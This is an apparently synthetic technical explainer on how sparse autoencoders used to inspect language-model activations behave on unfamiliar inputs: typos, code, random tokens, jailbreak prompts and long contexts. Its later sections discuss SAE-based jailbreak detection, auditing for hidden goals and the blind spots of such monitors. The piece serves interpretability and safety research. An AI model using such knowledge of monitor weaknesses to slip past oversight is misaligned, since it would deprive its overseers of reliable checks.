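# Generalisation of sparse autoencoders to inputs outside their training distribution

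## What a sparse autoencoder is and when an input lies outside its training data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study the internals of a language model. It takes a vector that the model computes while processing text and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. People can label many of these directions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions one from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to sycophantic praise and one from OpenAI's GPT-4 that responds to remarks about human flaws.

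Developers train an SAE on a sample of text, often in short pieces, and other people then apply it to long conversations, hostile prompts and specialist documents. Whether it still fits these inputs has to be tested, and the answer depends on how they differ from the training sample.

### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation. In a mid-sized model such as Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

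Individual neurons in a model are hard to interpret. Shu and colleagues give the example of one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions from the activations alone.

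It has two parts. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a list of latent values $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each latent takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ and adds a constant. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. Each latent also has one column of $W_{dec}$, called its decoder direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Together the directions form the dictionary, which has many more directions than $x$ has entries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents. The paper uses "latent" only for what the SAE has learned,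 to avoid confusing it with the concepts that the language model may represent. A latent that seems to track legal language in the training text may not track it elsewhere.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. For a dictionary of fixed size, using fewer latents generally worsens the reconstruction, so training has to balance the two terms. The weights are fixed after training, so the SAE can only reconstruct a new activation from the directions it has already learned.

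### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The older method takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ to be the L1 norm, the sum of the latent values. This gives a smooth training signal, but it penalises the size of the latent values as well as the number of active latents. For example, with a single latent whose true strength along a direction of length one is $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent is too weak whenever it is active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found this shrinkage in practice in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When they froze the choice of active latents and re-optimised only their values, the values rose on average in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

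Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and trains on squared error alone. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes the number of active latents without a coefficient to tune. Simple and complicated tokens must then use the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues call likely suboptimal. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations. After training, they replace the batch rule with a single fixed threshold.

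JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \ \text{ if } z > \theta, \quad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A threshold is useful for a latent whose raw value is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the constant in the encoder removes them but also makes every genuine value too small. A threshold removes them without changing the genuine values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the count of active latents directly. Because that count changes in jumps and gives no usable gradient for the threshold $\theta$, they estimate the gradient from the values close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, their method matched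 or slightly beat TopK in fidelity at equal sparsity.

On unfamiliar input, a TopK encoder still activates $k$ latents, while a threshold encoder may activate more or fewer.

### L0, FVU and delta loss

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually given as an average over many tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser description.

One of two common measures of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. As an example, suppose activations have two entries and an SAE has two latents whose directions are the two axes. If the L1 penalty has $\lambda = 2$, each active latent comes out too weak by 1.

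| Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 1 | 8 |
| (0, 4) | 1 | (0, 3) | 1 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 2 | (3, 3) | 2 | 8 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 |

The errors add up to 4 and the distances to 32, so the FVU is 4/32 = 0.125, at an average L0 of 1. A perfect SAE would score 0, and one no better than the mean would score 1. The denominator depends on the data, so a difference in FVU between two kinds of text can come from the spread of the activations as well as from the SAE's reconstruction errors.

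Delta loss measures how much the model's error in predicting the next token rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Delta loss and FVU can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU at several places inside the Gemma 2 models but consistently higher delta loss in the residual stream. They conjecture that small errors in the residual stream do more damage because all later layers read from it, whereas the output of a single sublayer is only a small part of that stream.

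How damaging an SAE appears also depends on the measure used. Some researchers report the share of the model's performance that the SAE recovers, compared with setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any replacement scores well on this measure. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2%, but splicing it into GPT-4 raises the prediction loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

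Good values of L0 and FVU are not enough to show that an SAE is useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation, and nobody would learn anything from it. Users want coverage, meaning a dictionary of manageable size that gives sparse and faithful descriptions over the whole range of inputs and concepts they care about.

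### How an input comes to lie outside the training data

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for an SAE when it is unlike the text that supplied the SAE's training activations. In the small example above, suppose a new text produces the activation (0, −4). Neither latent can represent that direction, so both are inactive, the reconstruction is (0, 0), and the squared error is 16, four times the total for the other four activations. L0 on this token is zero, so the input would seem especially simple if judged by sparsity alone. In a larger dictionary, many loosely related latents can instead activate, each reconstructing a small part of the unfamiliar vector.

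Length is the easiest of these shifts to overlook, because the text itself may be ordinary. An activation depends on earlier tokens, which the model draws on through attention. The activation at a pronoun on page forty of a novel can carry information from the previous thirty-nine pages. Gao and colleagues trained all their SAEs on sequences of only 64 tokens, and list as a limitation that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. Bussmann and colleagues used at most 128 tokens. When such an SAE is applied to a longer text, every token past its training length is at a position that its training data did not include.

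Text at any position can lie outside the training data because of its content or format. Source code, contracts in a rare language, deliberate misspellings and the special markers that separate the turns of a chat are all examples if the training sample had little of them. So are jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

The model can also change while the text stays the same. Turning a base model into a chat model takes further training, which alters the weights, so the same sentence produces somewhat different activations. There is still a strong reason to reuse the old SAE, because training new ones can take a lot of compute. The Gemma Scope collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Most of its SAEs are for base models, with a few for a chat model for comparison. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues,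 2024) tested SAEs from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on fine-tuned models and on longer contexts. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, Google's researchers instead trained the SAEs further on conversations.

In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines how narrow training on bad answers can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Its SAE has about 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. It was trained on activations from the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining documents with a context length of 1,024 tokens. The researchers then applied it to chats with post-trained versions of that model. This changed both the model and the text format, and chats longer than 1,024 tokens also included positions the SAE had not been trained on. If the reconstructions had been poor, the error alone would not have shown which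 change was responsible.

### Unfamiliar to the autoencoder, or to the model

The discussion so far concerns inputs that are new to the SAE. Whether they are also new to the language model is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because the SAE receives the text only as the model's activations.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built a case in which both hold. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that contains essentially no typos, and then trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same 650 million tokens. The model reads character by character, so a typo cannot change how the text splits into tokens. When the researchers put typos into a growing share of the words, the reconstruction error rose, and so did the number of distinct latents active over a story: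 by nearly 30% at layer 6 once every word had a typo. (They used L1 SAEs because the count has to be free to move.)

Suresh and colleagues treat the SAE as a stand-in for the model and interpret the additional latents as spurious concepts that the model itself infers. The shared training text supports this interpretation somewhat but doesn't prove it, because a fixed encoder could misrepresent an activation that the model's later layers handle well enough.

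Conversation can lie outside an SAE's training data even when the model itself was trained on it. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models using text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To find latents connected with refusal, they ran a harmful request and a refusal through the model. Such exchanges are routine for an instruction-tuned model but presumably rare on educational web pages.

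A variation on the typo experiment could produce the reverse case, where the text lies outside the model's training data but inside the SAE's. Suppose someone fed misspelt stories to the typo-free GPT-2 and trained a new SAE on the resulting activations. The model would still predict misspelt text poorly, but the SAE might well reconstruct its activations accurately. Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't show whether the text resembles the model's training data. A check on the model has to leave out the SAE, for instance by measuring the model's ordinary prediction loss on the text without splicing in the SAE's reconstruction. Delta loss then measures how much the reconstruction adds to that loss.

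### What published scores are scores of

Unfamiliar inputs matter to users because monitoring and auditing mostly involve looking for behaviour that is rare in ordinary text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor collection for the Gemma 3 models, lists jailbreak detection and "auditing games" among its hoped-for uses. In an auditing game, investigators try to find out whether a model is planning deceptively or pursuing a hidden goal.

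The fidelity figures published with an SAE usually measure how well it performs on text from its training distribution. McDougall and colleagues state that, unless they note otherwise, all their evaluations use text from the same distribution as the SAE's training data, and they compute L0, FVU and delta loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The first Gemma Scope report includes the same statement. For the Qwen3 SAEs, He and colleagues train on 90% of a sample of FineWeb-Edu and test on the remaining 10%. This is a sound way to compare two training methods, but it gives an auditor little idea of the error on the inputs being audited. Adding a few such inputs to the test set would hardly help, because if one token in a thousand had ten times the usual error, the average would rise by less than 1%.

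## What happens on unusual prompts

An unfamiliar activation can raise a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, the number of active latents (L0), or both. In a TopK autoencoder, only the error can rise because L0 is fixed. Neither measure is enough to identify the cause, which determines whether the fix is a larger dictionary, a better encoder or a looser sparsity limit.

### Missing directions, encoder errors and tight limits

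A sparse autoencoder may fail on an unusual prompt for three reasons. The dictionary may have no direction for a concept in the text. The dictionary may have the right directions, but the encoder may activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong values. Even if the dictionary and the encoder are fine, the activation may contain more concepts than the sparsity limit allows.

Suppose an SAE's dictionary consists of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new text produces the activation (3, 4). Two latents with values 3 and 4 reconstruct it exactly. If the SAE may use only one latent, the best choice is (0, 1) with value 4, which gives the reconstruction (0, 4). The squared error is 9, or 9/25 of the activation's squared norm (3² + 4² = 25). If the dictionary also contained the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as (3, 4), a single latent with value 5 would reconstruct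 the activation exactly.

Either a looser limit or a new direction would remove the 9 units of error, so you can't tell from the error alone which is appropriate. The limit was too tight if (3, 4) comes from two familiar concepts occurring together, but a direction was missing if it comes from one concept that the SAE never learned. In the second case, a looser limit would still bring the error to zero, but the user would get two latents that each stand for something else.

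When latents' directions overlap, the encoder can count part of an activation twice. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder sets each latent's value to the dot product of its direction with the activation. For the activation (3, 4), the values are 3, 4 and 5. If TopK keeps the two largest, the decoder returns 4 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 8). The squared error is 16 because both latents include the vertical part of the activation, whereas the third latent alone would reconstruct it exactly. Training can teach an encoder to avoid this double counting, but only for combinations of directions that occur in the training data.

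Real dictionaries are much larger relative to the activations. An SAE that the company Goodfire released for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 65,536 directions for activations with 4,096 entries. Any 4,096 independent directions are enough to write every possible activation exactly, provided that the values may be negative. Latent values can't be negative, but with so many directions this restriction probably matters little. (If the directions pointed at random, a dictionary with many more than twice as many directions as entries would almost certainly reach every activation with non-negative values. Learned directions aren't random, so this is only a guide.)

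When a concept has no direction of its own in the SAE's dictionary, the SAE usually uses extra latents to represent it before reconstruction error appears. Error appears when the encoder can't activate all the latents it needs. This nearly always happens, because an exact reconstruction could need thousands of latents and a typical SAE uses fewer than a hundred per token.

### What the remaining error contains

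Gao and colleagues found that even on familiar text, the error approaches a floor above zero as dictionaries grow. They speculated that activations contain some dense structure that no sparse code can capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs and about 247,000 activations from the Pile, a large public text collection.

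They mainly used a linear map to predict the SAE's error vector from the activation. They call the part of the error that the map predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. Across SAEs, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The size of the error was easier to predict, with linear probes explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. A dictionary with missing directions would make the error predictable in this way, because the error would contain whatever the activation has along those directions, and a linear map can extract that.

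How the error changes with dictionary size supports this reading. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, linear error shrank as dictionaries became wider, while nonlinear error stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues conclude that the concepts that don't yet have a latent are mostly in the linear part. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one for nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Some of the error may therefore not consist of missing concepts, and if so, a bigger dictionary of the same kind would not remove it.

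Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that picks latents for each activation separately, reduced total FVU by only 3% to 5% and barely changed nonlinear error. The dictionary and the number of latents used stayed the same. A greedy search may not find the best code, so the encoder could cause more of the error than this test shows, but its share looks small on ordinary text.

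They also found that larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so a small SAE can indicate where a larger one will do badly. Both kinds of error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error, so neither is safe to ignore.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

The encoder might account for more of the error on text less ordinary than the Pile. An obvious test is a prompt that is new only in how it combines familiar elements, such as a rental contract in rhyming verse. The dictionary may have directions for both contracts and verse, but the encoder was trained on few or no examples that combine them.

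Older sparse coding methods do not need a trained encoder, because they solve a small optimisation problem for every activation. An SAE encoder replaces this search with one fixed calculation, an approach known as amortisation. The encoder can miss better sparse codes, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a paper on vision models, calls this shortfall an amortisation gap. The gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code for every activation.

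Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, measured how this gap changes when concepts appear in new combinations. They generated artificial activations from known concepts and directions so they could check whether a method recovered the right concepts. In the simplest version, the training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data contain concept 1 with concept 3.

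SAEs failed on the new combinations. When the researchers kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a standard search method, the failure remained. When they gave FISTA the true directions, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every scale they tried. The main fault was therefore in the dictionary, whose directions pointed substantially the wrong way. This may seem odd for concepts that all appear in training. But if two concepts nearly always occur together, a blended direction like (0.6, 0.8) can describe the pair with one latent, and it fits badly when one of them turns up with a different partner. (That is one possible mechanism, and probably not the only one.)

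In principle, the activations contain enough information for a much better result. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. Under the assumptions of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a search can identify the active concepts from about 920 numbers, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 entries, which is enough for the search but not for the linear readout. However, the theory assumes a good dictionary, and finding one is the difficult part. A classical dictionary-learning method did better than SAEs on small problems but also failed with many concepts.

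In both studies, a better encoder alone brought little benefit. One used real activations from ordinary text and the other used artificial activations in new combinations, so neither tested real activations from unusual prompts. However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers using per-activation search with a learned dictionary beat those using TopK SAEs on all eight datasets they tested. This comparison changes the dictionary as well as the encoder, so it can't show which produced the gain.

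### Typos, verse and the energy score

Suresh and colleagues (ICML 2026) provide the most detailed measurements on unusual text. Their main experiment is the typo test on the small GPT-2. Each typo swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with one from a nearby key, or changes the capitalisation, so words keep their length. The number of active latents grew almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, reaching the rise of nearly 30% mentioned earlier, and varied very little between random choices of typos.

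Since the reconstruction error rose too, the researchers combined both effects in one number, which they call the energy score. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data. The second term sums the values of the active latents, each weighted by how rare the latent is. Here $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. A latent that fires on 1% of examples has weight log 99, or about 4.6, so a value of 2 on this latent adds about 9.2 to the score. A latent that fires on half of all examples has weight log 1 = 0, so it adds nothing, whatever its value. Latents that fire on more than half have negative weights, so they lower the score.

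Suresh and colleagues chose the scaling to make the two terms comparable. But their formula as written gives a token with the median error a first term of exactly 1, while the average scores they report are in the hundreds. Unless their code scales the error differently, the score mostly measures rare latents.

At layer 6, the average score was 527.9 on the clean stories and 568.7 when half of the words had typos. Without added typos, modern poetry averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. At lower typo rates, many misspelt stories scored no higher than clean ones.

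One detector flags every text that scores more than two standard deviations above the training average. It correctly classified 97.7% of clean stories and 99.8% of stories with typos in 80% of their words. The researchers also compared the score with Mahalanobis distance and entropy, neither of which needs an SAE. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random misspelt story scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

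| Method | AUC, typos in 20% of words | AUC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score performs best in both columns, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance is modest. Someone who only wants to detect unusual text could get most of the benefit from Mahalanobis distance, without training an SAE. An SAE also lets users look up which rare latents raised the score, provided the latents' labels are still accurate on such text.

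### Code and random tokens

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) counted active latents on English web text, source code, and sequences of random tokens. They used 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens for each kind of input, and existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B.

| Input | GPT-2 Small, mean L0 | GPT-2 Small, maximum | Gemma-2B, mean L0 | Gemma-2B, maximum |
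|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 | 165 | 60.3 | 237 |
| Code | 60.0 | 203 | 64.3 | 382 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 419 | 78.3 | 3,840 |

The average number of active latents rises in the expected order in both models. In Gemma-2B, however, the average for code is only 4 latents higher than for English, and the count on English has a standard deviation of more than 16. The count on a single token is therefore almost useless for telling code from English, although an average over a long document could still show the difference.

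A few random tokens activate an extreme number of latents in Gemma-2B's SAE. The maximum was 3,840, almost a quarter of the dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest an alarm at 500 latents, which they say could catch all such failures with almost no false alarms. It would catch only these extreme cases. Most random tokens in Gemma-2B are probably far below the threshold, since the average is 78 latents, and no token in GPT-2 Small reached it.

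Delta loss can be misleading, as a separate test with at most 64 latents per token shows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that its average size fell from 0.50 bits on English to 0.14 bits on random tokens in Gemma-2B, and from 0.22 to 0.06 in GPT-2 Small. By this measure, the SAE performs best on random tokens. This is because random tokens are unpredictable, so the model's loss is already close to its maximum without the SAE, and a bad reconstruction can't raise it much. A small delta loss on an unusual prompt is reassuring only if the model predicts the prompt reasonably well without the SAE.

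The same test supports the energy score's emphasis on rare latents. The researchers recorded which latents were active on a sample of English, then calculated a penalty for new text that activated any others. For Gemma-2B, this penalty was 0.12 bits on new English text and 1.67 bits on random tokens. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that relies even more directly on which latents are active. The detector averages each latent's value over a prompt at each layer, discards latents that are common everywhere, and keeps the strongest of the rest as a pattern that can be followed from layer to layer.

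The literature seems to lack comparable figures for rare languages and AI agent transcripts. Both gaps are significant for auditors. Code is a poor substitute for an agent transcript, which mixes code with instructions, tool outputs and the model's own earlier text.

### Misspelt exam questions and jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the Goodfire SAE, which reads the residual stream at layer 19. They added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. With typos in 5% of words, Llama's accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active latents rose with the typo rate.

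Some of this drop could have occurred because the typos disrupted questions that Llama had memorised. The researchers therefore repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have seen in training. With typos in 75% of words, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, and the number of active latents again rose, by up to 10.2%. Accuracy fell much less than on MMLU despite a much higher typo rate, so memorised wording may well have contributed to the MMLU result.

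They then ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public dataset through Llama and had another model judge the answers; 4,571 succeeded and 5,367 failed. At the final token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more latents overall than failed ones. The researchers also selected the 100 latents that correlated most with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. This second comparison is less informative than it looks, because choosing latents that correlate with success favours such a difference.

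A detector based on the number of additional latents classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly and was about equally accurate on successful and unsuccessful ones. Always guessing "unsuccessful" would have been correct for 54%. The signal is real but weak for monitoring. Every prompt in the test was a jailbreak attempt, so the test did not measure how often the detector would flag ordinary conversations, which make up nearly all of a monitor's traffic.

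Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that jailbreaks succeed less often when activations are replaced with SAE reconstructions, especially at low L0. The reconstructions may leave out part of what makes the jailbreaks work.

### Is the model outside its distribution, or only the autoencoder?

Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional latents in Llama as spurious concepts in the model itself, as they did with those in GPT-2. In the GPT-2 experiment, the shared training text gave this interpretation some support.

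Llama and its SAE, by contrast, were trained on different data. Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations between people and chatbots, while Llama's own training data are far broader. Both $s$ and $p_i$ in the energy score come from the SAE's training data, so the score measures distance from chat logs. An exam question or a children's story could score high even if it is ordinary for Llama.

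Comparing clean and misspelt versions of the same text removes part of this problem, because the subject and format stay constant. The chat logs presumably contain many typos from real users, so the SAE has had some chance to learn directions for misspelt words. This helps the paper's case somewhat, but chat logs are unlikely to contain much text with random typos in three quarters of the words.

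Llama's tokens are words and pieces of words, unlike those of the character-level GPT-2, so a misspelt word often splits into more tokens. If the researchers counted distinct latents over the whole prompt, as they did for GPT-2, some of the rise on misspelt questions could come from the extra tokens.

None of the controls varies the SAE's training text while keeping the language model fixed. That comparison could distinguish inputs that are unusual for Llama from inputs that are unusual for Goodfire's SAE. Retraining the GPT-2 SAE from three different random starting points gave nearly identical results, so the findings don't depend on a single training run. Using MMLU-CF addresses the concern that the model memorised test questions. In GPT-2, energy scores from different layers mostly agreed on which stories were unusual, so the choice of layer matters little there.

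The drop in MMLU accuracy is independent evidence that typos disturb Llama. It doesn't show that the additional latents represent this disturbance, because typos could lower accuracy and, separately, cause the SAE to activate more latents. A better check would hold the typo rate fixed and test whether Llama answers incorrectly more often on questions that activate more latents.

The jailbreak comparison comes closer to this because it relates the number of active latents (L0) to the model's behaviour on prompts of the same general kind. But an activation at the end of a prompt can already carry information about whether the model will comply. Successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks may therefore differ in L0 because the start of a compliant answer takes more latents to describe than the start of a refusal, even if neither prompt is unusual for the model.

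Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to bring the latent values on successful jailbreaks close to their average on unsuccessful ones. Llama then complied with 7% of 1,988 new jailbreaks, down from 46%. Its accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 percentage points, and it did not refuse more harmless requests. This is an impressive defence but weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The training target is the average of activations that led to refusals, so pushing a model towards it should produce refusals whether or not the original prompts were unusual.

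They applied the same method to question answering on error-filled speech transcripts, with clean versions of the passages as the target. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean passages. The gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the gain seems to be a general improvement at the task.

The best support for their view comes from a different fine-tuning experiment, which uses the SAE only to select the training text. The researchers divided misspelt stories into ten equal groups by energy score and trained a separate copy of the small GPT-2 on each group. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile ended with a loss more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. Selecting stories by Mahalanobis distance or entropy gave smaller gains. The energy score therefore picked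 out text that the model could learn more from, as expected if the score reflects how unfamiliar the text is to the model.

When they repeated this with Llama, the average score still rose with typos, from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of words. But selecting high-scoring text for training brought only minimal gains, which they explain by suggesting that Llama has probably seen many typos already. If so, the SAE's score rose considerably on text that was not very new to the model, as one would expect if much of the rise came from the SAE's own limits.

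## What happens on long contexts

Long documents are often within a language model's training distribution but outside its SAE's. Llama 3.1 accepts inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens, while the Llama Scope developers cut their SAEs' training documents to 1,024. In an 8,192-token document, seven eighths of the tokens are at positions absent from the SAE's training data. The effect on reconstruction varies widely between models. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, reconstructions broke down almost as soon as the text passed the training length, while in Llama 3.1 8B the error rose by only 12%.

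### Why position changes an activation

A token's position affects its activation in two ways. Some models encode word order by adding a position vector to the activation. Later tokens can also attend to more preceding text, so their activations can carry more information.

Reconstruction error varies with token position even within the context length used in training. Lieberum and colleagues found that, for SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error is close to zero at the start of a text and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. For SAEs that read the output of attention, it keeps rising with position, though only slightly after 100 tokens. They speculate that this is because attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to use. The first few tokens may also be easy to reconstruct because they have so little context that almost the same activations recur constantly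 in training.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked at the activations themselves. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which activations at a given position vary. In two language models it rose steadily with position, while an artificial signal with constant statistics showed almost no rise. They also found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. (For comparison, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of an activation with 2,304 entries, the size in Gemma 2 2B.)

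Lubana and colleagues treat intrinsic dimension as a rough guide to how many concepts an activation contains. But the SAE's training loss applies the same sparsity penalty or the same $k$ at every position, so a sparsity limit that suits token 50 may be too tight for token 5,000. They prove that if the limit is no larger than the local dimension, an SAE with low error must use different sets of latents for some activations that are very close.

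A small change in an activation can change which latents best encode it. For example, if a dictionary has directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a limit of one active latent, the best code for (5, 4.9) uses the first latent and the best code for (4.9, 5) uses the second. Latents could therefore switch on and off along a long document while the content hardly changes.

### GPT-2 Small beyond 128 tokens

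In some early tests from 2024, researchers ran 100,000 tokens of web text through GPT-2 Small at its full context of 1,024 tokens, then applied residual-stream SAEs trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. Reconstruction error, L0 and delta loss all looked normal up to position 128. At later positions all three rose sharply, so the SAEs' descriptions of the activations were neither sparse nor faithful. The effect was worst in roughly layers 1 to 4. In the last layers, the reconstructions did not degrade until about token 200.

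SAEs from early and late layers ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks that ask for a missing word. In the Children's Book Test, the question follows 20 sentences of a story, which is long compared with the SAEs' training sequences. GPT-2 Small answered 41.9% of 1,000 questions correctly without SAEs. It answered almost none correctly when reconstructions replaced an early layer's activations, but kept about two thirds of its accuracy when they replaced a late layer's. On LAMBADA, which has shorter passages, early-layer reconstructions did little harm and late-layer ones did more, so poorer SAEs at early layers cannot alone explain the Children's Book Test results.

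A closer look at layer 0 explains much of the failure there. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and its input to layer 0 is the sum of a token vector and a position vector:

$$x = e_{\text{token}} + p_{\text{position}}$$

Since the input at this point depends only on the token and its position, the researchers could generate all of the roughly 51 million combinations and see how an SAE trained on 128-token sequences responded to each. About 50 of its 24,576 latents responded mainly to position, and each of these covered a range of neighbouring positions. Neighbouring positions have nearly identical position vectors, so the sparsity penalty discourages a separate latent for each.

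Past position 128, two things go wrong:

1. The dictionary has no directions for the new position vectors. The encoder still computes a value for every latent, and some positional latents respond as they would to a much earlier position. The decoder then adds the directions for that earlier position to the reconstruction.
2. Latents for tokens become unreliable too. In training, the encoder had learned to cancel the effect of the first 128 position vectors on these latents, but it had no examples from which to learn this for the rest. Latents that should be silent become active. One latent that responds to arrows such as "->" also responded to the word fragment "leep" late in the context.

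The resulting error was significantly larger than that of a random vector of similar length. To see roughly how this can happen, suppose the true activation has length 5, and the unfamiliar position vector wrongly activates 1,000 latents with a value of 0.5 each. If their directions are random, they add up to a vector of length 0.5 × √1000, or about 15.8. The squared error is then about 250, ten times the squared length of the activation. A TopK encoder never activates 1,000 latents, so it could not fail in quite this way, but it could still choose the wrong ones.

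This account is less convincing for the later layers. Activations there are about ten times larger than at layer 0, so the position vector is only a small part of them, yet layers 1 to 4 had the worst errors. The average size of the activations barely changes with position, so size doesn't explain the errors either. Perhaps the model's first layers turn the position vector into other signals that are equally new to the SAE. One proposed check was to run only the token vector through the layer 0 SAE and add the position vector back by hand, but the researchers had not tried it.

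### Llama 3.1 8B beyond 1,024 tokens

The Llama Scope test showed much less degradation. It used 166 documents of more than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a benchmark of long texts, and cut each to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error averaged 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data. L0 rose from 50 to 55.

L0 could rise because, after training with TopK, He and colleagues replace it with a fixed threshold that gives 50 active latents on average over the training text. An activation with more content can then use more latents.

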